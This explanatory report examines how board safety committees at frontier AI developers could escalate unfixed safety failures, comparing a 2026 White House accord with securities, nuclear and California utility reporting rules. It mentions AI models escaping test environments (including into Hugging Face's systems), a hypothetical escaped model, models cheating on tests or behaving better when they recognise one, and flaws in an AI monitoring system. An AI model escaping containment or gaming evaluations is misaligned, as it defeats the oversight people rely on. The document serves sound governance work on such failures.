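# Escalation routes for unremedied safety failures at frontier AI developers

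## Board safety committees at frontier AI developers

A board safety committee is a group of directors who oversee the safety of their company's AI models. Regulators are most concerned with the committees at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In September 2026, the leaders of six frontier developers promised at the White House that each company would have a board safety committee.

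The difficult case for a committee is when oversight works at first and then stalls. Suppose the committee learns that a model can get out of its test environment and onto the internet. It records the failure and gives management a deadline to fix it. The deadline passes, nobody has shown that the problem is fixed, and the full board does nothing. The committee's members now need to know what they can do about the unremedied failure.

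Escalation means taking a safety failure to a person or body with power over those who left it unfixed. The board's safety committee may be able to halt the work itself through a binding decision, called a stop order here. If it cannot, the committee or its members can appeal to whoever appoints the board, inform investors, or report to an outside regulator. Each of these routes needs some support in law, in a contract or in the company's founding documents, and the White House promise provides very little.

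### Where a committee's power comes from

Shareholders elect a company's board of directors. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it has the final word on the company's business. Executives do the daily work, and directors depend heavily on them for information.

That dependence is the reason for having independent directors. Governance Authority's *Independent Director* defines an independent director as one who has no material relationship with the company beyond the board seat and takes no part in management. The same person can be independent for one purpose and not for another. For example, a director whose investment fund owns a large stake in the developer's main chip supplier might be well placed to judge executive pay but not whether to pause a training run.

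Every director owes fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders, but not to the public. These are legal obligations to act with reasonable care and to put the company's interests ahead of the director's own. A director of an ordinary corporation who wants to delay a release must therefore be able to justify the delay as good for the company. This is often easy, since a dangerous product brings lawsuits and drives customers away, but it gets harder when the profit is large and the harm would fall mostly on strangers.

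A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic is one, and OpenAI's for-profit company became one in October 2025. This structure gives directors room to put safety ahead of revenue, but they decide how to balance the two. Under Delaware's statute, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over that balance, so people whom a model might harm have no right to sue under it.

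A board committee is a group of directors to whom the board delegates part of its work. In Delaware, the legal home of most US corporations, a committee can use many of the board's powers, but only as far as a board resolution or the company's bylaws allow. What a safety committee can do therefore depends heavily on the exact wording of its charter. A committee with authority to delay a release can issue a stop order that management must obey, but one authorized only to "review and recommend" cannot.

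A board safety committee usually gets its authority from the board it may need to oppose. The board usually wrote the committee's charter and, unless another document prevents it, can rewrite the charter, replace the committee's members or dissolve the committee. If three members of a nine-person board sit on the committee, the other six directors can outvote them.

When a company does business with its controlling shareholder, for instance by selling it assets, the board often forms a special committee to negotiate on behalf of the other shareholders. EIN Presswire's *Special Committees in Conflict Transactions*, a practitioners' guide, recommends that such a committee consist only of disinterested and independent directors, have a clear and comprehensive mandate, work independently and document what it does. These recommendations are also sensible for a board safety committee.

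Section 144 of Delaware's corporation statute gives a board and a controlling shareholder a selfish reason to leave a special committee alone when it reviews a conflicted deal, because approval by a committee with at least two disinterested directors can help protect the deal from legal challenge. The section offers no equivalent protection for the decision to release an AI model, so a board loses no protection under it by overruling its safety committee.

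### The White House Accord

President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord) on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. The signatories, as listed by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, were:

- Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google
- Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic
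- Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta
- Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI
- Elon Musk, for xAI
- Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia

Later government statements name SpaceX instead of xAI because Musk had merged xAI into SpaceX in February, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) reported. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among several other executives who attended the meeting but did not sign. The Accord does not cover Microsoft or Amazon, though both train their own models.

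Trump posted the text, a single page plus a page of signatures, on his Truth Social platform. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. It starts from the principle that developers should have internal processes to ensure that "any issues are promptly identified and resolved", and then sets out four layers of controls and audits:

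1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should also keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether problems get fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, here called an outside assessor, who assesses whether the controls work.
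4. An independent committee of the board that oversees and receives reports from all of these people, and whose job is also "to ensure any issues identified are remediated".

The language about hacking followed months in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments, in one OpenAI case into the systems of Hugging Face, another technology company.

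The Accord is voluntary. It creates no federal requirement, penalties or certification process, and assigns no agency to supervise compliance, according to a legal analysis in the National Law Review. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories nevertheless wrote that, whether or not the law requires these measures, "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

Executives signed the Accord, but only a board can create a board committee and give it powers. Brockman's signature, for example, is in part a promise that OpenAI's directors will do something. Zuckerberg has more power to keep such a promise at Meta, where he holds a majority of the votes and can choose the directors, than a signatory who answers to a board that somebody else appoints.

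The Accord set no deadlines. The first were set on 3 December 2026, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

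The commitment on board committees is weaker than the rest. In the White House's words, carried by CNA (2026), each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by 31 January to review compliance with the Accord. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a committee could meet on time in January, and fully satisfy the December timetable, with an auditor who started a few weeks earlier and has found nothing yet.

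### What the text leaves out

Consider again the committee whose deadline has passed. It would find little help in the Accord.

The only indication of timing is the word "promptly". There is no fixed number of days, no requirement to fix more serious problems faster, and no requirement that anyone set a deadline. The deadline in the example exists only because the committee chose to set one.

The Accord also sets out no next step for the committee. The committee is supposed to "ensure" that problems get fixed, but the Accord gives it no means of doing so. The text mentions no authority to stop a release, no budget for independent advice and no right to take a problem to anyone above the board. According to the National Law Review's analysis, the Accord sets no rules for the committee's work and requires no particular response to a grave finding from an auditor. Any power the committee has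 comes from its charter, and the Accord does not mention charters.

The Accord also contains no test for which directors are independent enough to serve. It does not specify who qualifies as an independent auditor, what methods auditors should use, or whether anyone outside the company will see their reports.

The Accord names no regulator, so it does not tell directors whom to contact if they want to report an unremedied failure to the federal government. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 does not solve this problem. It invites developers to submit their most powerful models for a government security review up to 30 days before release, but Tech Times reported that the order expressly rules out being read as a mandatory licensing or pre-clearance scheme. Trump has also talked of a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but, according to Hindustan Times, did not name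 its members or explain how it would work.

The agreement's brevity is partly defensible. The National Law Review's analysis calls the omissions about auditors understandable in a short voluntary agreement, and argues that a general duty to have effective, tested controls may age better than detailed technical rules. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The argument about ageing is good for technical standards, which could be obsolete within a year, but much weaker for the gaps that matter here. A rule that the committee must set a deadline, and tell a particular person when the deadline passes, has no technical content, so the next model would not make it out of date.

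### Whether the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the promise

A company can face legal consequences for breaking a public promise, even a voluntary one. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces it. Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) summarises the FTC's test for deception. A representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably, and it must be material, meaning that it matters to the consumer's decision.

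The argument would apply to the Accord if a developer told the public that an independent committee of its board makes sure safety problems get fixed, when the committee did not exist or had reported a grave problem that the board had ignored for months. The developer would have misled customers who relied on that claim when deciding whose model to trust with their data or their business. Zweifel-Keegan argues in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, an opinion piece of October 2026, that the FTC can enforce commitments like those in the Accord. State attorneys general have very similar powers under their own consumer protection laws. Lawyers were already discussing the idea in 2023, when seven AI companies made an earlier set of voluntary commitments at the White House.

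FTC chair Andrew Ferguson attended the September meeting and is a vice chair of the task force that agreed the December dates. The agency is also investigating whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have harmed consumers through unfair or deceptive practices. The Indian Express, citing a person with knowledge of the inquiry, reported in *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* that it will probably look at harm from rogue AI systems. However, the investigation began before the signing and reportedly concerns the companies' earlier conduct.

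A case built on the Accord would face several difficulties, starting with proving that anyone had broken it. The Accord sets no deadline, so a developer can nearly always reply that the work is under way, even though "ensure", read literally, makes every unfixed problem a breach. The FTC would have a much stronger case against a plainly false statement, such as a developer announcing that it had fixed every problem its auditor found when the committee's minutes recorded that it had not.

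Materiality is another obstacle. In comments on an FTC proposal about the accuracy of AI answers, the International Center for Law & Economics stressed that liability ordinarily requires a material representation, omission or promise likely to mislead reasonable consumers. It doubted that the major AI providers' statements gave the FTC a workable case even on accuracy. Customers know they are paying for accuracy, but the workings of a board committee matter less to most people choosing a chatbot, although a bank or hospital buying access to a model might well ask about them.

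The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review earlier investigations and orders for theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* describes the result as a dual approach, with the agency cutting back on enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursuing companies for false statements about them. A broken safety promise looks more like a false statement, so the policy probably still allows the FTC to bring a case over one.

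Even a successful case could leave a dangerous model in service for years before the company faced a heavy penalty. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order, and heavy penalties follow only if the company violates the order. Facebook paid no fine in 2011 when it settled charges of breaking its privacy promises. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

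The main problem for the committee in the example is that it can neither start an FTC case nor oblige the agency to open one. The Accord does not require companies to publish their audit reports, so the FTC might never learn of the failure unless someone inside the company disclosed it. The threat of an investigation could still help the committee persuade a reluctant board, particularly if the company has repeated the Accord's promises in its own marketing.

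### Listed and private developers

The routes open to a committee depend partly on whether the developer is listed, meaning that its own shares or its parent's shares trade on a public exchange. Listed developers have duties to inform investors that private developers mostly lack. Five of the six signatories are now listed.

Anthropic is the newest publicly traded developer. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026; WBUR, *Anthropic begins trading on the Nasdaq*, 2026). SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. Reuters (2026), in its item on the December meeting, gives tickers for Anthropic and SpaceX but not for OpenAI.

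| Developer | Status | Board committee covering safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed (ANT) | – |
| Google | Listed through its parent, Alphabet (GOOGL) | – |
| Meta | Listed (META) | – |
| Nvidia | Listed (NVDA) | – |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Listed (SPCX) | – |
| OpenAI | Private | Safety and Security Committee |

A dash marks a company whose choice of committee under the Accord was still unclear in early December 2026. OpenAI's committee predates the Accord. Anthropic's more unusual feature is a trust that elects four of its seven directors. A company with no dedicated safety committee could try to meet the promise by giving the job to its audit committee, which at a listed company already consists of independent directors. Those directors tend to have finance backgrounds, and the Accord does not require anyone on the committee to understand AI.

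OpenAI may soon go public, since Tech Times reported in June that it was preparing its own filing. A listing would not by itself make a safety committee more independent of whoever controls the company, because Nasdaq exempts companies in which one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors from its rule that a majority of the board be independent. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic is a controlled company of this kind.

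## Laws in other industries that force an uncorrected problem to be reported

Laws in finance, nuclear power and electricity already cover the situation the Accord leaves open, in which people inside a company know about a serious problem and the company does not fix it. These laws provide for reporting the problem to a regulator, but they differ considerably in who reports it, how quickly, and whether that person has a choice.

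Two of these rules, both from US securities law, already bind the five listed signatories of the Accord, though none of the rules was written for AI models. These two help a safety committee only when the failure also involves a breach of the law.

### Auditors who find illegal acts

Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in December 1995. It covers accounting firms that audit the financial statements of companies with securities registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. It also covers audits of companies that have filed to register shares but haven't yet sold any, so it would apply to OpenAI if the company filed for a public listing.

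Under the U.S. Code, the process begins when an auditor finds information indicating that an illegal act "has or may have occurred". An illegal act is a violation of any law or binding regulation, including breaches of environmental or export law as well as accounting fraud. The auditor must judge whether such an act is likely to have occurred and how it could affect the company's accounts, including through fines and damages. Unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, the auditor then tells management and makes sure the board's audit committee knows.

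What happens next depends on the company's response. The auditor must report to the full board on reaching three conclusions:

- The illegal act has a material effect on the financial statements.
- Senior management has not taken "timely and appropriate" action to remedy it, and the board has not made management do so.
- The auditor can reasonably expect the inaction to justify changing its standard audit report or resigning.

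If the board receives the auditor's report on a Monday, the company must notify the SEC by the end of Tuesday and give the auditor a copy of the notice. If the auditor has not received the copy by then, it must send its own report to the SEC by the end of Wednesday. Even if the auditor resigns, it must still send the report.

The SEC can fine an auditor who wilfully fails to make this report, and anyone else who caused the violation, which could include a director who persuaded the auditor not to report. The auditor is also protected from private lawsuits over the report's findings.

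The committee whose deadline has passed would struggle to use Section 10A. A developer may have broken no law when its model escapes the test environment. Even if it has, the violation must have a material effect on the company's accounts, and a fine of a few million dollars would have little effect on a company valued at $2 trillion, as Anthropic was when it listed. The reporting duty also falls only on the financial auditor, not on the Accord's outside assessor.

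Auditors and companies make fewer than ten of these reports a year, according to the SEC notice *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Reinstatement without Change* (2025). The number was so low that the SEC let the rule's paperwork approval lapse in 2021. It asked for the approval back only because it might someday receive ten or more reports within a year. A 2008 SEC notice classes the reports as investigative records, so outsiders cannot easily find out what happened after each one.

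The count may be low because the threat works. A board whose auditor is about to go to the SEC has a very strong reason to fix the problem first. It may also be low because auditors avoid reaching the three conclusions. Each conclusion is a matter of judgment, the company pays the auditor's fees, and an auditor who reaches all three will probably lose the client. Both explanations are probably partly true. For an AI rule, the two-day sequence at the end looks more worth copying than the three judgments before it.

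Section 10A also gives audit committees some powers that the Accord does not give safety committees. An audit committee can hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must pay them the amount the committee decides. Committee members may not take consulting fees from the company or be affiliated with it. The committee must have a procedure for employees to raise accounting concerns anonymously. US stock exchanges may not list a company that breaks these requirements.

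The statute lets the audit committee hire advisers "as it determines necessary to carry out its duties", and those duties would arguably include any safety work the board assigned to it, such as the Accord's oversight job. A separate safety committee would need its charter to give it the power to hire advisers.

### A board committee that can go to the SEC

The closest existing match to an AI safety committee with a route to a regulator is in the SEC's rules for lawyers, known as Part 205. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 required the SEC to write rules making companies' lawyers report evidence of wrongdoing to senior people inside the company. As the SEC explained when it adopted the rules in 2003, a lawyer who gets no proper response from the chief legal officer or chief executive must take the evidence to the audit committee, another committee of outside directors, or the full board.

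As an alternative, a company can set up a qualified legal compliance committee in advance. Under the official text published by the SEC (2012), the committee must include a member of the audit committee and at least two other directors whom the company does not employ, directly or indirectly. The board can give the role to an existing committee that meets these conditions. The committee must also have written procedures for receiving and considering reports in confidence.

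Once a report arrives, the committee works as follows:

1. It informs the chief legal officer and the chief executive, unless the lawyer who made the report went around them because telling them would have been futile.
2. It decides whether an investigation is necessary. If so, it notifies the audit committee or the full board, has the chief legal officer or outside lawyers investigate, and hires any experts it considers necessary.
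3. When the investigation ends, it decides by majority vote what response to recommend, and gives the results to the chief legal officer, the chief executive and the board.
4. If the company fails "in any material respect" to carry out an appropriate response that the committee recommended, the committee can notify the SEC, again by majority vote.

The last step does not need approval from the full board. On a committee of three, it needs only two directors' votes, even if every other director on the board objects. Part 205 gives a lone dissenter on the committee no separate route.

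The rule gives the committee "authority and responsibility" to take appropriate action, but only the authority to notify the SEC, so the committee can choose not to. The rule also sets no deadline for the company to adopt the committee's recommendation, or for the committee to report that the company has not. A committee could recommend a fix in January, hear in June that the work was going well, and still be waiting in December without breaking the rule.

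The reporting duty extends beyond securities fraud. A "material violation" also includes a material breach of fiduciary duty and a similar material violation of any US federal or state law. The definition of a fiduciary breach expressly includes "nonfeasance" and "abdication of duty". A board that knowingly leaves a grave safety failure unfixed might therefore be committing a material violation, even if the original failure broke no law. That argument would be hard to win in most cases, but it would give a committee of this kind a reason to investigate.

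Reporting the failure to the committee is another difficulty, because Part 205 relies on reports from lawyers. A safety engineer who finds the failure would probably need to persuade one of the company's lawyers to report it. That lawyer must also be doing work connected with the SEC, but this includes advising on what the company has to put in its filings. A lawyer who learned of the escaped model while drafting the risk section of an annual report would qualify.

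A company has some reason to form the committee because it appeals to in-house counsel. A lawyer who reports to it has met the duty to report and need not judge whether the company's response was good enough. The drawback for the company is that a few directors gain the power to take its problems to the SEC. A board also cannot create the committee to deal with a problem that a lawyer has already raised.

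The SEC can fine a lawyer who breaks the rules in Part 205, or bar the lawyer from practising before it. Part 205 sets no penalty for committee members who decide not to notify the SEC, and it gives shareholders and the public no right to sue over a breach. It also does not stop the board from replacing or dissolving the committee before the committee votes.

Companies can choose whether to set up a committee, and Part 205 does not require those that do to register it with the SEC or publish its decisions. The rule therefore produces no official count of how many companies have a committee or how often committees have used their power. Without that record, the rule can be judged as a model for AI only by its wording.

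Part 205 also lets an individual lawyer report to the SEC without the company's consent, but only in narrow circumstances. One is to prevent a violation likely to cause substantial injury to the "financial interest or property" of the company or its investors. Injury to members of the public does not count, because the SEC's job is to protect investors. This seriously limits the use of Part 205 for AI safety. Even a safety committee that used its power perfectly would be reporting a dangerous model to an agency with no particular expertise in AI and no authority over model releases. An equivalent power to report to an AI regulator would need separate drafting.

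### Personal duties in the nuclear industry

US nuclear law puts the duty to report on individuals. Section 206 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 applies to directors and responsible officers (executives with authority over the regulated work) of firms that build, own, operate or supply parts for nuclear facilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses these facilities, set out the detailed rules in Part 21, *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (eCFR, 1977).

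A defect in a part that matters for safety, or a failure to comply with nuclear law, becomes reportable if it could create a "substantial safety hazard", which the rule defines as a loss of safety function that causes a major reduction in the protection of public health and safety. The rule sets a maximum time for every stage.

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a supplier completes the documents that first identify a faulty valve. It has 60 days, until 30 April, to work out whether the fault could create a substantial safety hazard. If it could, someone must tell a director or responsible officer within five working days, by 7 May. That person then has two days, until 9 May, to notify the NRC by fax or telephone, and 30 days, until 6 June, to send a written report. The regulator therefore hears about the valve within ten weeks even if everyone takes the maximum time. Firms must also evaluate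 problems and inform their directors "as soon as practicable", so they should not normally take that long.

If a firm cannot finish its evaluation within 60 days, it must send the NRC an interim report by that deadline, describing the problem and giving a date for finishing the evaluation. A similar rule would be useful for AI, where engineers may need months to understand why a model behaved as it did.

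The written report must cover the corrective action, who is responsible for it, and how long it has taken or will take. Because the NRC receives these details along with the news of the defect, it can follow up when the repair deadline passes.

Unlike both securities rules, Part 21 requires the firm to report the defect whether or not it is fixing it. Nobody has to judge whether management's response was timely or appropriate, as they must for a Section 10A report. A director cannot delay notifying the NRC on the grounds that management has promised a repair by the end of the month. The drawback is that the regulator also receives reports about problems that firms are already handling well.

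Any director who obtains the information must notify the NRC, unless the director knows that somebody has already done so in writing. A director can ask a colleague to make the notification but remains responsible for it. The duty is personal, so a director outvoted eight to one would still have it. This gives a safety committee overruled by the rest of the board a stronger position than Part 205 does.

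A director or responsible officer who "knowingly and consciously" fails to give notice faces a civil penalty, and a wilful violation can be a crime. The NRC can also penalise the firm. Firms must post the rules prominently at their sites, keep their evaluations for at least five years, and let the NRC inspect them.

Under Part 21, a firm can delay the whole timetable by being slow to write things down. The 60 days run from "discovery", which the rule defines as the completion of the documents that first identify the problem. An AI developer could cause the same delay under a rule whose deadline ran from the date a committee recorded a failure.

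Nuclear plant operators meet this reporting duty mostly through separate event-reporting rules, so Part 21 has more practical effect on their suppliers. The NRC still uses Part 21 nearly fifty years after adopting it, and in March 2026 amended it to cover plants licensed under Part 53 of its regulations.

Part 21 would be difficult to copy for AI without changes. A nuclear supplier can compare a valve with the technical requirements in the purchase contract, and the NRC has long-established categories for the safety functions of a reactor. Frontier developers have no such shared specification, so an AI version would need another standard for judging failures. One option is the developer's own published safety commitments, but a developer could then reduce what it had to report by promising less.

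### Board safety committees at California's utilities

Among these examples, only California has a statute that already expects companies to have board safety committees. The state created its system in 2019, after its electric utilities' power lines had started several catastrophic wildfires. Section 8389 of the Public Utilities Code, reproduced by FindLaw, offers each utility a one-year certificate. To get one, a utility must have a board safety committee whose members have relevant safety experience, and board-level reporting on safety to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the utilities, and the state's Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety.

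The certificate is valuable to a utility because wildfires are extremely expensive. Energy Safety's *Certificate (Formerly Safety Certification) FAQ* explains that when a utility with a certificate asks the CPUC to let it recover the costs of a fire it caused, the CPUC presumes that the utility acted reasonably unless someone shows otherwise. The certificate may also limit what the utility has to repay to a state wildfire fund.

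Every quarter, the utility must tell both bodies what its board safety committee recommended and summarise what it has done about the recommendations in its previous filing. If the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety has reason to doubt the filing, it must carry out an audit. The documents submitted for the certificate are public.

This would help the committee whose deadline has passed. A regulator would already have its recommendation, and within about three months management would have to explain what it had done. Directors would not need to accuse anyone or hold a difficult vote, because the filing is required whether or not there is a dispute.

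The utilities make these filings. *Pacific Gas and Electric Company's Quarterly Notification* (2025) lists the safety committee's recommendations and a summary of their implementation among its contents, and PG&E (2026) filed under the same requirement in August.

The statute is weaker when a utility ignores its board committee. To get a certificate, a utility must agree to follow the recommendations of state safety culture assessments and must be carrying out its wildfire plan. It only has to report on the committee's recommendations, not carry them out. A utility could apparently reject a recommendation, say so in its next filing, and keep its certificate. The law also has no process for revoking a certificate, although the state can decline to issue the next one. Energy Safety warns that a certificate does not mean a utility has taken every possible step to prevent fires.

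### Six steps for PG&E

California went further with Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E), which entered bankruptcy in 2019 after a series of wildfires. When the CPUC approved the company's plan to leave bankruptcy in May 2020, it imposed a special enforcement process as a condition. CPUC's *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement Process* sets out six steps:

1. **Enhanced reporting.** PG&E submits a plan to correct the problem within 20 days, with the approval of its chief risk officer.
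2. **Oversight of management and operations.** The board's safety committee must approve the plan as well. One of its representatives appears before the CPUC every quarter, with the chief risk officer, to report progress.
3. **An independent monitor.** An outsider oversees the repair work, can hire experts, and reports to both the CPUC and PG&E's board.
4. **A chief restructuring officer.** PG&E must hire an executive from a list that a third party draws up. This person takes full management responsibility for the corrective plan and reports to the board's safety committee on safety issues.
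5. **A receiver.** The CPUC asks a court to put someone else in control of the business.
6. **Review of the licence.** The CPUC can attach conditions to PG&E's permission to operate, or revoke it.

If PG&E misses the deadline for meeting the conditions of its Step 1 plan, the CPUC moves it to Step 2, unless the company has made enough progress to justify more time. The CPUC can also skip steps after certain events. For example, it can move PG&E directly to Step 2 after an incident that destroys at least 1,000 homes or commercial buildings and appears to result from PG&E's failure to follow the rules or manage its system prudently.

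PG&E must itself report most triggering events within five business days of any senior manager learning of one. Failing to report a systemic safety problem is a trigger for Step 2, so hiding a problem can leave the company in a worse position than admitting it.

The CPUC has used the process once, and only its first step. The commission's president wrote to PG&E on 24 November 2020 that staff would investigate whether to start the process (Batjer, 2020). The commission placed PG&E in Step 1 on 15 April 2021 because in 2020 the company had not given enough priority to clearing vegetation near its highest-risk power lines. According to a draft of the CPUC's *Resolution M-4852* (2021), the trigger was insufficient progress on approved safety investments.

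PG&E submitted its plan about three weeks later and then reported every 90 days. In August 2021, the commission's president opened a second inquiry, this time into whether to move the company to a higher step. The timeline in CPUC's *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement of PG&E* shows no move beyond Step 1. CPUC (2022) announced on 1 December 2022 that PG&E had completed the corrective actions and could leave Step 1, almost 20 months after entering it.

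The process seems to have fixed the problem it targeted. The commission's executive director, Rachel Peterson, said the oversight had led PG&E to correct "this specific safety failure", NBC Bay Area reported. By then, the company was doing the vast majority of its extra tree clearing where the fire risk was greatest. Among the four sets of rules, this is the clearest case of a regulator's pressure leading to a repair, although the claim that PG&E corrected the failure comes from the regulator itself.

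The process was also slow. Two years passed between the commission's first letter and PG&E's exit, and the letter concerned work from 2020. An AI developer might release several new models in that time, so a version for AI would need much shorter periods, or a power to halt the work while the company prepared its plan.

The tougher steps are untested, so nobody knows whether the CPUC would put a restructuring officer into PG&E or ask a court for a receiver, and a threat has less effect if the company thinks it unlikely. A regulator's other decisions can also weaken the threat. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom's utilities commission moves to pass electricity rate hikes, other industry-friendly measures* (2026) describes a proposed decision that would let PG&E avoid most of the damage costs of two fires, including the Dixie fire, which burned in 2021 while the company was in Step 1. The proposal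 rejects consumer advocates' claims that PG&E was negligent. That conclusion may be correct, but the company could then go through a major fire and an enforcement process at the same time and pay relatively little for either.

The CPUC also has much more power over PG&E than any US agency has over a frontier developer. It sets the company's prices and controls its permission to operate, and it could demand the six steps because PG&E needed its approval to leave bankruptcy. A government could still copy the quarterly filing of committee recommendations fairly easily, since that requires only a law making companies file and a body to receive the filings, not a licensing system.

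### Duty or permission

Whether the law requires reporting or only permits it matters most to the people who do the reporting. A director who must report can tell colleagues that the law left no alternative, while one who is only permitted to report has to justify the decision to people who will probably see it as disloyal and may have a say in whether the director stays on the board. Directors are therefore likely to leave a permission unused when relations on the board are worst.

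People with a duty to report may avoid learning or writing down whatever would trigger it. Auditors can hesitate to reach the three conclusions in Section 10A, and nuclear suppliers can put off the documents that start the 60-day period. The best protection is a trigger that depends as little as possible on the judgment of the person who must report. A missed deadline is a good trigger, because once the committee has set a date and said what counts as proof of a fix, anyone can check whether the proof has arrived.

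| Rule | What triggers a report | Duty or permission | Deadline | Who reports | Who faces a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 10A | An illegal act, material to the accounts, that the company has not remedied | Duty | Fixed once the board has the auditor's report: one business day, then one more for the auditor | The company, or else its auditor | The auditor and anyone who caused the auditor's violation |
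| Part 205 compliance committee | The company does not carry out the response the committee recommended | Permission | None | The committee, by majority vote | No penalty for a committee that stays silent; lawyers who break their own duties |
| 10 CFR Part 21 | A defect or violation that could create a substantial safety hazard, even if a repair is under way | Duty | Fixed: 60 days to evaluate, 5 working days to tell a director or officer, 2 days to notify the NRC, 30 days for the written report | Any director or responsible officer who has the information | Individuals and the company |
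| California safety certificate | The end of each quarter | Condition of a voluntary certificate | Fixed: quarterly | The utility | The utility, which may not get its next certificate |
| PG&E's six steps | Listed events, such as poor progress on safety work | Duty | Fixed for reporting (5 business days); flexible for repairs | PG&E | PG&E, up to the loss of its licence |

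## Recording a safety failure and setting the deadline

A committee can show that a deadline has passed only if it wrote down what management had to fix, by when, and what would count as proof. The Accord leaves this to each committee.

### How a finding reaches the committee

The company's internal safety team will probably find most failures, because it works with the models every day, but its findings usually go through management first. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders at OpenAI assesses models and safeguards and advises the company's leadership, while the board's Safety and Security Committee provides oversight. A well-meaning manager can delay a finding, for instance by waiting until the engineers are sure of the cause.

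Outside assessors depend less on management. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams, Kara and colleagues, 2026) recommends that assessors share their findings with a designated senior employee responsible for safety and publish a report at least every quarter, including any recommendations the company has not yet addressed. A committee could check management's account against that list. Because the designated employee may be the person who left the problem unfixed, the committee can insist on receiving the findings at the same time.

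Employees can also raise concerns through channels such as the one in OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The last source is a post-incident review, which usually has the best evidence but comes after the damage.

Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has been writing a protocol that will define which model behaviours staff must escalate, their severity, and who can decide to pause or restart the work. The protocol's published description gives no severity level at which the board's committee must be told about an incident. A committee could set one itself, for example by asking to be told within 24 hours whenever a model gets out of its test environment.

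### What a written finding contains

A usable finding can fit on one page. This invented example continues the case of the escaped model.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| The failure | On 1 March, a model in a closed test environment reached the public internet |
| The evidence | Network logs and transcripts of the model's actions, kept where neither the model nor the team running the test can alter them |
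| The standard breached | The company's published commitment to isolate such tests |
| The interim restriction | No further hacking tests on this model or models derived from it |
| The person responsible | The head of research infrastructure, by name |
| The test of a fix | 3,000 supervised runs without one unauthorised connection |
| The date | 31 March |
| Who checks | An outside assessor who took no part in the repair and reports directly to the committee |

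Without a standard, management can reply that nothing went wrong. The obvious choice is the developer's own safety framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, is the company's official safety framework under California law and the public summary of its framework under the EU's code of practice. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, points out that this document largely covers models deployed outside the company. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework also covers models used internally, so a finding about a research prototype might have to cite that instead.

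How to test a fix depends on the type of failure. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities, which have a specific and feasible technical fix, from behavioural flaws, which cover most problems with how models act. Engineers can fix a network vulnerability and check that it is gone, but they can only make a model cheat on tests less often, so the committee has to decide what rate is acceptable and how many trials are needed to measure it. If 3,000 independent trials produce no failure, the committee can be about 95% confident that the true rate under those conditions is below 1 in 1,000. The conditions need to be realistic, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

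It is also worth having someone independent check that a failure has been fixed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring system in a review that ended in August. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI may well have fixed everything, but a committee using the form above would keep the finding open until somebody had checked.

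### When the deadline arrives

If nobody has produced the agreed proof by the deadline, the failure is unremedied, even if the engineers say they are nearly finished. Management will often give a more complicated answer than "we haven't fixed it", and the committee needs a different response to each such answer.

Management may have fixed only part of the problem, for example by blocking the route the model used last time but not similar ones. The committee can then close that part, keep the restriction in place for the rest and set a new deadline for fixing it. It should also record the missed deadline, because otherwise a series of partial repairs could delay a full fix indefinitely.

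Management may dispute the finding by arguing that the model did nothing wrong or that the test is unfair. It could be right, so the committee needs someone independent of both sides to decide, preferably within days. The restriction should stay in force in the meantime, because otherwise management could lift it just by objecting.

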